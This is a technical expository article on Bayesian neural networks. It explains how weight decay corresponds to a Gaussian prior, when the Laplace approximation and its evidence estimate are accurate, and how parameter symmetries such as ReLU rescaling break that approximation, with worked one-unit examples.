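# Regularization, parameter symmetries and the breakdown of Gaussian posterior approximations in neural networks

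## Weight posteriors, Gaussian approximations and symmetries

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Ordinary training searches for a single setting of the weights that makes the function's outputs agree with a set of examples. Bayesian statistics instead treats the weights as uncertain. It starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the weights before any data are observed, and uses the examples to update it to a posterior, which is the distribution given the data. Predictions average over many plausible networks, and the spread of their predictions serves as an error bar. The same calculation yields a score for comparing whole models.

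For a network with millions of weights, nobody can compute the posterior exactly. A substitute that takes less computation is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with its spread set by the curvature of the loss there. David MacKay applied this idea to neural networks in 1992, and Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022) count a version of it among the best-performing methods of Bayesian inference for networks in *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning*. The approximation can fail because networks are redundant, meaning that different weights can compute exactly the same function. These equivalent weights often form whole curves and surfaces in weight space, and a Gaussian does not have that shape. The size of the resulting error depends on which redundancies an architecture has and how the training penalty affects them.

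### The posterior and weight decay

Write w for the vector of all d weights and D for the n training examples. Bayes' rule gives the posterior as

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D).

The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the observed data. The denominator p(D), called the evidence, is the probability of the data with the weights integrated out. It does not depend on w, so it does not affect which weights are most probable, but it differs between models and can be used to compare them.

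The standard training losses are negative log-likelihoods. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Half the squared error is, up to a constant, minus the log density of Gaussian noise with unit variance. If L(w) denotes the mean loss per example, then −log p(D | w) equals nL(w) plus a constant. For the prior, *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (2020) follows what it describes as typical practice in Bayesian deep learning, an isotropic Gaussian: every weight has mean zero and the same variance 1/λ, where λ is the prior precision. Minus the log of the posterior is then

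V(w) = nL(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² + constant.

The weights ŵ that minimize V are the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution, the point of highest posterior density. Dividing V by n gives the mean loss plus (λ/2n)‖w‖² and does not change which weights minimize it. Practitioners call minimizing this objective training with weight decay. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) write the same penalty as half a coefficient times the squared norm. If we call that coefficient μ, then λ = nμ.

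For a dataset of 50,000 images and μ = 0.0005, the prior precision is 25, so each weight has a prior variance of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The conversion depends on how the training script defines the loss and penalty. If the script omits the factor of 1/2 in front of the penalty, the precision doubles. If a regression model assumes noise variance σ² but the script minimizes half the squared error, λ becomes nμ/σ².

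Practitioners often keep μ when they move to a larger dataset, so the implied prior tightens. With μ = 0.0005 and five million examples, the prior's precision is 2,500 and its standard deviation is only 0.02. Textbook asymptotics instead hold λ fixed as n grows, so μ = λ/n shrinks towards zero and the data eventually outweigh the prior. *The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions* (Katsevich, 2023) covers both cases with one notation. The posterior density is proportional to exp(−n v(w)), where v is the mean loss plus 1/n times the negative log prior, which may stay fixed or grow in proportion to n. With a fixed prior, v approaches the data loss and becomes flat in the directions where the data loss is flat. With a fixed μ, the penalty keeps the same weight in v at every n. Whether a claim about what happens "with enough data" is true can therefore depend on the convention used.

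The identity λ = nμ concerns the function that training minimizes, but D'Angelo and colleagues argue that this function does not explain why weight decay helps. They trained a ResNet18 image classifier on CIFAR-10 with several initial learning rates and lowered the rate to a common small value after 250 epochs. Runs with the same decay coefficient ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and hence the same regularized loss, but their test errors differed. The paper concludes that weight decay works by changing the dynamics of training. In Bayesian terms, these solutions have equal posterior density, so the density at a solution cannot explain the differences in test error.

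The correspondence also depends on the optimizer. Plain stochastic gradient descent with weight decay updates the weights by w ← (1 − δ)w − η∇L, where η is the learning rate and δ is the fraction of each weight removed per step. This is the same step as gradient descent on L(w) + (δ/2η)‖w‖², so μ = δ/η. Adam divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. AdamW, the variant that Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) introduced in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, applies the decay outside that division. They prove that when the divisors differ between coordinates, no single penalty coefficient reproduces the decoupled update. In the idealized case where each weight has a constant divisor sᵢ, decoupled decay is equivalent to a penalty on each weight proportional to sᵢwᵢ², which corresponds to a Gaussian prior with a separate precision for each weight. In practice,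 the divisors change at every step and depend on the data through the gradients, and a prior may not depend on the data.

According to *Adam-family Methods with Decoupled Weight Decay in Deep Learning* (2023), AdamW has no clear objective function. The paper proposes a variant, AdamD, whose decay coefficient is exactly that of a quadratic penalty. Loshchilov and Hutter also describe Aitchison's Bayesian interpretation, in which decay describes how the best value of a weight drifts from one training step to the next. This drift assumption does not supply a prior over the final weights. For a network trained with AdamW, nμ is therefore at best a rough guide to λ, and the trained weights need not be the MAP solution for any simple prior.

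### The Laplace approximation and the evidence

At the MAP solution the gradient of V vanishes, so the expansion of V to second order has no linear term:

V(w) ≈ V(ŵ) + ½(w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ), with H = n∇²L(ŵ) + λI.

Here ∇²L is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and I is the identity matrix. Exponentiating the negative of this expression gives a Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹, which is the Laplace approximation. Let h₁, …, h_d be the eigenvalues of n∇²L(ŵ), the curvatures that come from the data alone. Along the direction with curvature hᵢ, the Gaussian has variance 1/(hᵢ + λ). With λ = 25, the prior standard deviation is 0.2. The posterior standard deviation is 0.1 in a direction with h = 75 and remains 0.2 in a direction with h = 0.

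The evidence follows from the same expansion, because the integral of exp(−½uᵀHu) over all u is (2π)^(d/2) det(H)^(−1/2). After the prior's own normalizing constant cancels the factors of 2π, the result is

log p(D) ≈ log p(D | ŵ) − (λ/2)‖ŵ‖² − ½ Σᵢ log(1 + hᵢ/λ).

Antorán and colleagues use an equivalent formula to choose λ. The last sum measures how much the data have narrowed the distribution. In the example above, the direction with h = 75 lowers the log evidence by ½ log 4, about 0.69, and the direction with h = 0 leaves it unchanged. A model with many sharply determined weights therefore has to fit the data better to reach the same log evidence.

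Now hold λ fixed and let n grow. Each hᵢ equals n times a curvature kᵢ of the mean loss, and if every kᵢ is positive, log(1 + nkᵢ/λ) is close to log n plus a constant. Keeping only the terms that grow leaves

log p(D) ≈ log p(D | ŵ) − (d/2) log n.

This is the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians usually multiply by −2. At n = 50,000, each extra weight has to raise the log-likelihood by more than about 5.4 to improve the criterion.

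That derivation assumes that no kᵢ is zero and that λ stays fixed as n grows, and both assumptions are doubtful in a neural network. If some kᵢ is zero, its term does not grow like log n, so d/2 is the wrong coefficient; at degenerate minima the learning coefficient replaces it. If μ stays fixed instead of λ, then hᵢ/λ = kᵢ/μ, the n cancels, and the log n term disappears. The penalty (nμ/2)‖ŵ‖² is then the only term besides the log-likelihood that grows with n.

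### Computing the curvature

Almost nobody computes H exactly for a large network. The data part of the Hessian splits by the chain rule into two sums over the examples:

n∇²L = Σᵢ JᵢᵀAᵢJᵢ + Σᵢ Σₖ rᵢₖ∇²fₖ(xᵢ).

Jᵢ contains the first derivatives of the network's outputs on example i with respect to the weights, Aᵢ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to those outputs, and rᵢₖ is the first derivative of the loss with respect to the k-th output, fₖ. The sum of the terms JᵢᵀAᵢJᵢ is the Gauss–Newton matrix. The remaining sum is zero when the network fits every example perfectly under squared error, or when the outputs are linear in the weights. Practitioners drop it mainly because, as *FSP-Laplace* (2024) explains, the Gauss–Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues even where the true Hessian does. The Gauss–Newton matrix is also the exact Hessian of the loss when the network is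 replaced by its first-order expansion around ŵ, which matters for how one predicts from the Gaussian.

Size remains a problem. One of the image classifiers that Loshchilov and Hutter trained has 11.6 million weights, and a full matrix for it would have more than 10¹⁴ entries. Three cheaper versions are common:

- The diagonal version keeps one variance per weight and discards every correlation. *Laplace Redux* (2021) records that MacKay advised against it, though later work found it usable in sufficiently deep networks.
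- The Kronecker-factored version, KFAC, keeps one block per layer and writes each block as a product of two small matrices. For a layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 units, this cuts a block of 10¹² entries to about two million. According to *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (2022), the factorization is exact for a single example and approximate for a sum over many.
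- The last-layer version puts a Gaussian on the final weight matrix only and holds all other weights at their trained values.

The rank of the Gauss–Newton matrix is also at most the number of training examples times the number of outputs. For 50,000 images and ten classes that is 500,000, so in the 11.6-million-weight network at least eleven million directions have zero curvature from the data. In those directions, the posterior variance under the full Gauss–Newton Laplace approximation equals the prior variance.

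### When the expansion is accurate

The derivation replaces V everywhere by its quadratic expansion at one point, ŵ. This works only if ŵ is a minimum in the interior of weight space and nearly all posterior probability lies close to it. A second mode of equal height and width would hold as much probability as the first, but the approximation leaves it out. The matrix H must also be positive definite, since otherwise the Gaussian has no finite covariance and the integral diverges. Third- and higher-order terms of V must be small across the region that holds the probability. Katsevich's theorem formalizes these conditions by assuming that V has a unique global minimizer in the interior, four continuous derivatives near it, a positive definite Hessian there, and at least linear growth with distance farther out.

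Computing the approximation does not reveal whether these conditions hold, because the Gauss–Newton matrix plus λI is positive definite at every point of weight space, whether or not that point is a minimum. Training may not have reached a minimum, since practitioners almost never train to convergence, as Antorán and colleagues point out.

The remaining condition is that the number of data points n is large enough relative to the number of weights d. In units that make the curvature of v equal to one, each coordinate of a posterior draw lies about 1/√n from the centre, so the whole draw lies about √(d/n) away. The cubic term of V = nv is then of order n(d/n)^(3/2) = √(d³/n). Early error bounds had this size and so required n to be much larger than d³. This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that every draw lies along the direction in which the third derivative is largest. For a typical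 draw, the cubic term is of order d/√n.

Recent proofs measure the error of the Gaussian approximation in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the true posterior and the Gaussian give to any event. *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein von Mises Theorem* (2023) studies the classical theorem that posteriors become Gaussian as data accumulate. With d parameters and n observations, its bound on the error is of order d/√n, apart from factors that depend on the model. Katsevich shows that this rate can't be improved in general. In a logistic regression model, the error is at least a constant times d/√n, so n must be much larger than d² for the approximation to be accurate. In a multinomial model, the error is multiplied by an extra factor that can itself grow with d.

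The leading error of the Gaussian approximation is a skew caused by the cubic term in the expansion of the log posterior. This term has opposite signs on opposite sides of ŵ, so it moves probability from one side to the other, and its effect cancels for events that are symmetric about ŵ. Katsevich corrects the skew by multiplying the Gaussian by one plus an explicit cubic polynomial, computed from third derivatives of the log posterior. With d fixed, this generally reduces the error from order 1/√n to order 1/n.

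Katsevich and Katsevich (2026), in *High-dimensional Laplace asymptotics up to the concentration threshold*, expand the logarithm of the evidence integral and bound the remainder. The plain Laplace formula for log p(D) has an error of order d²/n. One correction term reduces this to d³/n², and each further term multiplies the error by another factor of d/n, so the evidence remains computable in a range where the Gaussian is already a poor description of the posterior. The method stops working when d is no longer small compared with n, because the posterior then generally does not concentrate near its mode. Even the first correction requires third and fourth derivatives of the log posterior, which makes it impractical for a large network.

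All of these conditions fail by a wide margin if d is the raw number of weights. The classifier with 11.6 million weights has 232 weights for every training image. Any hope for neural networks rests on a smaller count, the effective dimension. Spokoiny (2022), in *Dimension free non-asymptotic bounds on the accuracy of high dimensional Laplace approximation*, defines it, for an isotropic prior, as

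p_eff = Σᵢ hᵢ/(hᵢ + λ).

A direction adds nearly one to this sum if the data determine it much more sharply than the prior does, and nearly zero if the data barely constrain it. Spokoiny bounds the error by a quantity of order √(p_eff³/n). For this bound to be small with 50,000 examples, the effective dimension would have to be well below 37. Weight decay helps because its quadratic penalty adds curvature but contributes nothing to third and higher derivatives, so a larger λ lowers the effective dimension without making V any less quadratic. This is also why Spokoiny stresses that the prior continues to affect the posterior in high dimensions.

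*A unified theory of the high-dimensional Laplace approximation* (Katsevich and Spokoiny, 2025) merges the competing bounds into a product of two factors, an effective dimension and a measure of how far the log posterior departs from a quadratic. Both depend on a user-chosen matrix that sets the units of distance in weight space. Choosing units that shrink one factor enlarges the other, so the best choice balances the two. Up to model-dependent factors, the product is small when the number of examples n is much larger than the square of the effective dimension. With 50,000 examples, that means an effective dimension well below about 220. In the paper's test case, recovering a function from blurred and noisy measurements, a good choice of matrix gives a bound that does not depend on the number of coefficients.

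None of this transfers directly to neural networks. Spokoiny's main theorem assumes a concave log-likelihood, a kind of assumption he calls unrealistic for deep networks. Katsevich and Spokoiny's error bound doesn't require convexity, but it still assumes a unique global minimizer, which the symmetries of a network rule out.

### Symmetries and orbits

A symmetry is a change of weights that leaves the network's function the same for every input. Symmetries can be combined and reversed, so they form groups in the mathematical sense, and the orbit of a weight vector is the set of all weights that a group of symmetries can reach from it. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, catalogue the known cases. A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show the ones that matter here:

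f(x) = a₁σ(b₁x) + a₂σ(b₂x).

Here σ is the activation function, b₁ and b₂ are the incoming weights, and a₁ and a₂ are the outgoing weights. Let a = (3, −1) and b = (1, 2).

Suppose σ is the ReLU function, which returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a ReLU's input by c > 0 multiplies its output by c, so multiplying b₁ by c and dividing a₁ by c leaves the unit's output, after weighting by a₁, unchanged. For example, 1.5·ReLU(2x) equals 3·ReLU(x) for every x. Under this rescaling symmetry, the orbit of the first unit is the curve a₁b₁ = 3 with b₁ > 0. If the unit has a bias, a constant added to its input, the bias must also be multiplied by c.

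Permutation symmetry holds for any activation function, as long as the units share it. Swapping (a₁, b₁) with (a₂, b₂) reorders the sum and gives a = (−1, 3), b = (2, 1). No continuous path of symmetries connects the two settings.

An odd activation function such as tanh satisfies σ(−z) = −σ(z), so flipping the signs of both a₁ and b₁ leaves the output unchanged. Each unit's signs can be flipped independently, which gives a two-unit tanh network four equivalent sign combinations. The two units can also be swapped, which brings the total to eight equivalent weight settings.

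If σ is the identity, the network is linear and computes (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x, which for these weights is x. Rotating both vectors by 90 degrees gives a = (1, 3) and b = (−2, 1), and the sum of products is still 1. The same holds for every other angle. Rotations are part of a larger symmetry group, because one can apply any invertible matrix to the incoming weights and undo it in the outgoing ones, but only rotations and reflections preserve the length of every vector. Linear networks are mainly a theoretical model, but the same structure occurs in the attention layers of transformers, the architecture behind large language models. There the query and key matrices enter only through their product, so one can insert an invertible matrix and its inverse between them without changing the result. For an attention head of width 64, the group of these matrices has 4,096 dimensions.

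Normalization layers produce a symmetry that needs no compensating change elsewhere. Batch normalization subtracts from each unit's input its mean over a batch of examples and divides by its standard deviation. If b₁ grows from 1 to 10, the mean and standard deviation also grow tenfold, so the normalized value stays the same. Antorán and colleagues define scale invariance generally as the case where the weights split into two groups and multiplying one group by any positive number leaves the function unchanged. The orbit is a ray from the point where those weights are zero, excluding that point.

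| Symmetry | Where it occurs | Kind | Orbit for a layer of h units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | ReLU and similar activations | continuous | surface of up to h dimensions |
| Permutation | units with the same activation | discrete | up to h! points |
| Sign flip | tanh and other odd activations | discrete | up to 2^h points |
| Invertible linear map, including rotation | linear layers, attention | continuous | surface of up to h² dimensions |
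| Scale invariance | batch normalization | continuous | one ray for each unit |

A continuous symmetry forces the Hessian of the data loss to be singular at every minimum that the symmetry moves. Let w* be such a minimum, and let w(s) be a smooth curve within its orbit that starts at w* with nonzero velocity t. The network's function is the same all along the curve, and so is the data loss. Every point of the curve is therefore also a minimum, and the gradient ∇L(w(s)) is zero for every s. Differentiating that equation at s = 0 gives

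∇²L(w*) t = 0.

At a minimum, the velocity t is an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue zero. For example, a single ReLU unit with one training example, x = 1 and y = 1, has loss ½(ab − 1)² for positive b. At a = b = 1 all four entries of the Hessian equal 1, so its eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The eigenvector for 0 is (1, −1), which is tangent to the curve ab = 1. An orbit with m dimensions gives m independent directions with eigenvalue zero, so without a prior the Hessian cannot be inverted and the Laplace covariance does not exist. The Gauss–Newton matrix has these zero eigenvalues at every point of weight space, not only at minima, because the outputs are constant along the curve and so Jᵢt = 0 for each example.

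Points related by a discrete symmetry have the same local curvature. If P is the matrix that exchanges two units, then L(Pw) = L(w) for all w, and differentiating twice shows that the Hessian at Pw* is P∇²L(w*)Pᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues as the Hessian at w*. If w* lies at the bottom of a well-shaped bowl, Pw* lies at the bottom of an identical bowl elsewhere. Exchanging units or flipping signs also preserves ‖w‖, so under an isotropic prior the posterior density is the same at both points. A Gaussian centered at one of them can therefore approximate the posterior well nearby but miss the region around the other entirely.

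Continuous symmetries make the Hessian singular at minima of the data loss, but with weight decay the MAP solution ŵ is usually not such a minimum. It satisfies n∇L(ŵ) = −λŵ, so the gradients of the data loss and the penalty cancel. Whether a continuous symmetry still produces a flat direction at ŵ depends on how ‖w‖² changes along the orbit.

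## How weight decay acts on the ReLU rescaling symmetry

All weights on a ReLU rescaling orbit compute the same function, but ‖w‖² varies along the orbit, so weight decay favours some of them over others. For a single unit, the minimum, the curvature and the error of the Gaussian approximation can all be calculated exactly.

### One unit in full

Take a network with one hidden unit, a·ReLU(bx), and suppose that a, b and all inputs x are positive. The unit is then always active and the output is abx. If the labels carry Gaussian noise of variance σ², the data part of the negative log posterior is ½κ(ab − β)² plus a constant. Here β is the least-squares slope, and κ = Σᵢxᵢ²/σ² measures how sharply the data determine it. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, use the same model to study the choice of prior precision. The regularized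 loss is

V(a, b) = ½κ(ab − β)² + ½λ(a² + b²).

Without decay, every point on the curve ab = β is a minimum. With decay, a minimum has to satisfy

κ(ab − β)b + λa = 0 and κ(ab − β)a + λb = 0.

Multiplying the first equation by a and the second by b and subtracting leaves λ(a² − b²) = 0, so a = b. If t is the common value, then

t² = β − λ/κ.

This requires β to be larger than λ/κ. For a smaller positive β, the minimum is at a = b = 0 and the unit contributes nothing.

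The shift by λ/κ arises because the penalty is linear in the product u = ab once the weights are balanced. Among all pairs with a given product u, ½(a² + b²) is smallest when a = b, where it equals u. Minimizing V therefore amounts to minimizing ½κ(u − β)² + λu. The lasso has the same kind of penalty. It is a regression method that shrinks every coefficient by a fixed amount and sets the small ones to zero.

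The Hessian of V at the minimum has κt² + λ on the diagonal and κt² − λ off it. Its eigenvalues are

- 2κt² in the direction (1, 1), which crosses the curve, and
- 2λ in the direction (1, −1), which is tangent to the orbit.

With 50,000 examples and μ = 0.0005, λ is 25. If the inputs have mean square 1 and the noise has variance 1, κ is 50,000. For β = 1, t² is then 0.9995 and the eigenvalues are 99,950 and 50.

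The penalty's own second derivative contributes λ of the 2λ curvature along the tangent. The other λ comes from the data loss, because the orbit curves away from the tangent. A step of length ε along the tangent lowers the product by ε²/2. At the minimum, the data loss has slope −λ with respect to the product, because the penalty keeps the product slightly below β. The step therefore raises the data loss by λε²/2. Without the prior this slope would be zero, so all of the curvature in this direction is due to the prior.

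The Gauss–Newton matrix omits the second half of the curvature along the tangent, because a step in that direction does not change the output to first order. With the prior added, the matrix has eigenvalues 2κt² + λ across the curve and λ along it. The Gauss–Newton version of the Laplace approximation therefore gives the tangent direction the prior variance, 1/λ, while the exact Hessian gives it 1/(2λ).

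Doubling the data at fixed λ doubles the curvature across the orbit but leaves the curvature along it at 2λ. If μ is fixed instead, λ also doubles and both curvatures grow. The growth along the orbit still comes from the tighter prior, because the likelihood is the same at every point on the orbit.

### The posterior along the orbit

The curvature at the minimum does not show how the posterior behaves farther along the orbit. For that, replace a and b by their product and half the logarithm of their ratio:

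u = ab, s = ½ log(a/b).

Then a = √u·eˢ and b = √u·e⁻ˢ, and a rescaling changes s while leaving u fixed. The Jacobian of this change of variables has absolute value 1, so areas stay the same and no extra factor enters the density. Since a² + b² = 2u cosh 2s, the loss becomes

V = ½κ(u − β)² + λu cosh 2s.

If the data determine the product sharply, u stays close to β. Along the orbit at u = β, the posterior density is proportional to exp(−λβ cosh 2s). Its integral over all s is K₀(λβ), where K₀ is a modified Bessel function of the second kind, a standard function that numerical libraries provide. The Gaussian approximation replaces cosh 2s by 1 + 2s², which gives the integral e^(−λβ)·√(π/(2λβ)). The ratio of the two integrals depends only on λβ:

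| λβ | Balanced weight √β, in prior standard deviations | Gaussian integral divided by exact integral |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 1.005 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.012 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 1.48 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 2.63 |

For large λβ the relative error is close to 1/(8λβ), so λβ should be well above 1 to keep the error small. Since the prior standard deviation is 1/√λ, the balanced weights should lie several prior standard deviations from zero. The number of examples affects this criterion only through λ. At fixed λ, more data would make the product more certain but would not change the error along the orbit.

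At λβ = 0.01 the exact density is nearly flat over a long stretch of the orbit, then drops abruptly, falling below 1% of its peak by the time a is 1,000 times b. The Gaussian in s has a standard deviation of 5, which corresponds to a being about 22,000 times b. In the plane of a and b, the exact density follows the curve out along both axes. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) samples the linear version of this model, in which both weights can also be negative. Under a weak prior, it finds a butterfly-shaped posterior with one wing for each sign.

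As λ goes to zero, K₀(λβ) grows without limit. Without a prior, the orbit has infinite length in s and constant density, so no normalized posterior exists. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) describes the consequence for a sampler, finding that adding equal Gaussian noise to every weight, as the simplest schemes do, makes the difference between the squared weights diverge.

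The change of variables preserves area, so the determinant of the Hessian is 4κλt² in both coordinate systems, and the Laplace estimate of the evidence is the same. The errors in the table therefore carry over to the evidence when the data determine the product sharply. Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix adds a further error. The determinant of that matrix, λ(2κt² + λ), is about half as large when κβ is much larger than λ, so the evidence comes out too large by another factor of about √2, or 0.35 in the log evidence for this one unit. Neither more data nor a larger λβ removes this error.

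The Gaussian over a and b can also have the wrong shape even when its integral is accurate, because the posterior follows a curved ridge and the Gaussian is a straight ellipse. In the example with λβ = 25, one standard deviation along the tangent is 0.14. A step of that length lowers the product by 0.01, more than twice the standard deviation of 0.0045 to which the data constrain it. Much of the Gaussian therefore lies on weights that fit the data poorly, even though its integral is off by only 0.5%.

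At one standard deviation along the tangent, the regularized loss exceeds its quadratic approximation by κ/(32λ²), which is 2.5 in this example. The ellipse matches the posterior only if this excess is small and λβ is large. The excess grows in proportion to the number of examples n if λ is fixed, but falls as 1/n if μ is fixed, reaching 0.025 at five million examples. How much the mismatch matters depends on whether one uses the Gaussian only to estimate the evidence or also to sample weights.

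### Balanced weights in larger networks

In a larger network, a hidden unit has a vector of incoming weights v and a vector of outgoing weights w. Leaving biases aside, multiplying v by c and dividing w by c changes the unit's share of the squared norm to c²‖v‖² + ‖w‖²/c². This is smallest at c² = ‖w‖/‖v‖, where both vectors have norm √(‖v‖‖w‖). If the norms differ, making them equal in this way therefore lowers the penalty without changing the function. *PathProx* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calls the resulting equality of incoming and outgoing norms at every such unit, at the minimum of the regularized loss, the Neural Balance Theorem. The theorem covers networks of any depth and convolutional networks, where a channel takes the place of a unit.

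After balancing, ½(‖v‖² + ‖w‖²) equals ‖v‖‖w‖, so weight decay penalizes the product of the norms. This penalty is the many-weight version of the term λu, and it can likewise set all of a unit's weights to zero. The norm product also replaces β in the λβ criterion, at least for a unit with as many incoming as outgoing weights.

A bias rescales together with the incoming weights, so the balance condition depends on whether training penalizes biases. If it does, the bias counts as one more incoming weight. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) proves that at any local minimum of the regularized loss, the squared norm of a layer's weights plus that of its biases equals the squared norm of the next layer's weights. Similarly, a single unit with incoming norm 3 and bias 4 is balanced when its outgoing norm is 5. If biases are exempt, *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (Parhi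 and Nowak, 2023) notes that only the weight norms have to match. Balancing the same unit would then bring both norms to √15, about 3.9, and increase its bias to about 5.2. Exempting biases therefore changes which point on the orbit is balanced.

In a deep network, the outgoing weights of one layer are the incoming weights of the next, so balancing one unit disturbs its neighbours. *Equi-normalization of Neural Networks* (Stock, Graham and colleagues, 2019) nevertheless proves that exactly one rescaling balances all units at once, the one with the smallest norm. It also proves that its algorithm, which balances one layer after another in repeated sweeps, converges to this rescaling.

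Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, give a shorter argument for uniqueness. They call the squared norm of the weights, without biases, the network's mass, and they look for the rescaling that minimizes it. Let e^(zᵢ) be the factor that multiplies the incoming weights of unit i. A weight Wᵢⱼ from unit j to unit i then becomes Wᵢⱼe^(zᵢ − zⱼ), and the mass is

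Σ Wᵢⱼ² exp(2zᵢ − 2zⱼ).

Inputs and outputs cannot be rescaled, so their z is fixed at zero. Each term is the exponential of a linear function and hence convex. The sum is strictly convex if every change in the z's changes at least one exponent. This holds when a chain of nonzero weights connects each unit to an input, because the input's z is fixed and keeping every exponent the same would then fix every z along the chain. If such a chain also connects each unit to an output, the mass goes to infinity whenever any factor goes to zero or infinity. Because the mass is also strictly convex, it has exactly one minimum and no other stationary point.

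Weight decay therefore removes every flat direction that ReLU rescaling alone would cause in the loss. The proof also shows that a network can be at a stationary point of the regularized loss only if it is at the minimum-mass point on its orbit. Laurent and colleagues point out that, by continuity, any network away from that point has a higher training loss than infinitely many other networks with the same function.

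### Whether training reaches the balanced point

Laurent and colleagues tested this on OptuNet, a 392-parameter convolutional network that classifies MNIST handwritten digits. They trained copies with weight decay, used convex optimization to find the minimum-mass rescaling of each, and compared its mass with that of the trained network. The trained networks never reached the minimum. The mass excludes biases, but this does not explain the gap, because OptuNet has biases only in its last layer, and rescaling hidden units does not change those biases.

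This is probably because the networks did not train for long enough. In the one-unit example, the curvature across the orbit is about 2,000 times the curvature along it, so gradient descent needs about 2,000 times as long to settle along the orbit as across it. *On regularization of gradient descent, layer imbalance and flat minima* (2020) describes the path for a product of scalar weights with weight decay. Training first moves to the region where the data loss is minimal, then slides along it while the weights become more equal.

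The speed of this slide has a simple formula. In the limit of small steps, without decay, training preserves the difference between the squared incoming and outgoing norms of every unit exactly, as Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved. For one unit, the reason is that the data loss L depends only on ab, so a·∂L/∂a equals b·∂L/∂b and the data contribute equally to the changes in a² and b². Weight decay adds −μa and −μb to the two rates of change, which gives

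a² − b² = (a₀² − b₀²) e^(−2μτ).

Here a₀ and b₀ are the initial weights and τ is the training time, measured as the learning rate summed over all steps. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives this decay for every unit of a two-layer ReLU network, counting the bias among the incoming weights. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves the same rate for networks built from products of tensors. Its proof uses only the symmetry of the loss, so the result holds however the tensors are connected.

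For OptuNet, Laurent and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with batches of 64 images and a decay coefficient of 0.0002. They trained for 60 epochs, with a learning rate that started at 0.04 and halved after epochs 15 and 30. With 60,000 training images, the total training time τ is about 1,130, so decay alone would leave about 64% of the initial imbalance. The formula therefore predicts that the network would not reach minimum mass with these settings. This estimate assumes that they used no momentum, which accumulates past gradients and lengthens the effective step.

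The same paper trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, with a larger learning rate, a decay coefficient of 0.0005 and momentum of 0.9. For these settings, the formula predicts that the imbalance between a pair of layers related by rescaling shrinks by a factor of about 50,000. Normalization layers change which layers are related in this way, so the figure is only a rough guide. Still, the OptuNet result does not support Laurent and colleagues' general statement that networks always seem subject to scaling symmetries despite weight decay. Whether a network ends near balance depends on the product of the decay coefficient, the learning rate and the number of steps.

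Pal and Rai's experiments also show this dependence on the network. They rescaled trained networks to balance their weights before fitting the Laplace approximation. This made little difference for the last layer of ResNets trained on CIFAR-100, because the weights were already close to balance. For a plain convolutional network on CIFAR-10, it lowered the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, from 0.248 to 0.130. Rescaling does not change the function the network computes, so the improvement came entirely from where on the orbit the Gaussian was centred.

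*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* reports that gradient noise from small batches also shrinks the imbalance, and that weight decay makes it shrink faster. The noise therefore helps training approach balance even when μ is small. But the paper also finds that the noise equalizes the gradient fluctuations of the two layers, which leaves their norms only approximately equal. Longer training with the same noise would therefore not bring the weights exactly to the MAP solution. Yang and colleagues argue that stochastic gradient descent minimizes the regularized loss inefficiently, and they propose an algorithm that works directly on the norm products.

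An imbalance that does not affect the predictions can be large relative to the width of the posterior. In the example with λ = 25 and β = 1, if a = 2 and b = ½, the product is still 1, but s is 0.69, about seven posterior standard deviations from the balanced point. The log posterior density is about 28 lower than at the balanced point. The slope of V with respect to s is λ(a² − b²), or about 94, whereas the Laplace approximation assumes it is zero.

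In networks without normalization layers, balancing the weights after training and before computing the curvature removes the slope along the rescaling orbits without changing any prediction. This takes little computation, but the result is still not a MAP solution if training also stopped before converging in other directions.

### Layer norms under the posterior

Balance is a property of the point with the highest posterior density. Typical draws from the posterior need not be balanced, and Kobialka and colleagues prove by exactly how much they differ on average. Consider a ReLU network without biases, with prior precision λ on every weight. Let d₁ and d₂ be the numbers of weights in two adjacent layers, with weight matrices W₁ and W₂. Then

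E‖W₁‖² − E‖W₂‖² = (d₁ − d₂)/λ,

where E is the average over the exact posterior and ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries.

The orbit coordinate s gives a short derivation. Take a unit with p incoming and q outgoing weights, and write the two norms as √u·eˢ and √u·e⁻ˢ. A longer vector in p dimensions has more possible positions, in proportion to its norm to the power p − 1, and the same holds for the outgoing vector with q. Together these factors multiply the density of s by e^((p−q)s), so with everything else fixed the density is proportional to

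exp(−λu cosh 2s + (p − q)s).

This density vanishes at both ends, so its derivative integrates to zero. The average of 2λu sinh 2s therefore equals p − q. Since 2u sinh 2s is the difference between the squared norms, that difference averages (p − q)/λ. Summing these averages over the units between two layers gives the identity. Kobialka and colleagues derive it differently, from an equality between layers that Du, Hu and Lee established for gradients.

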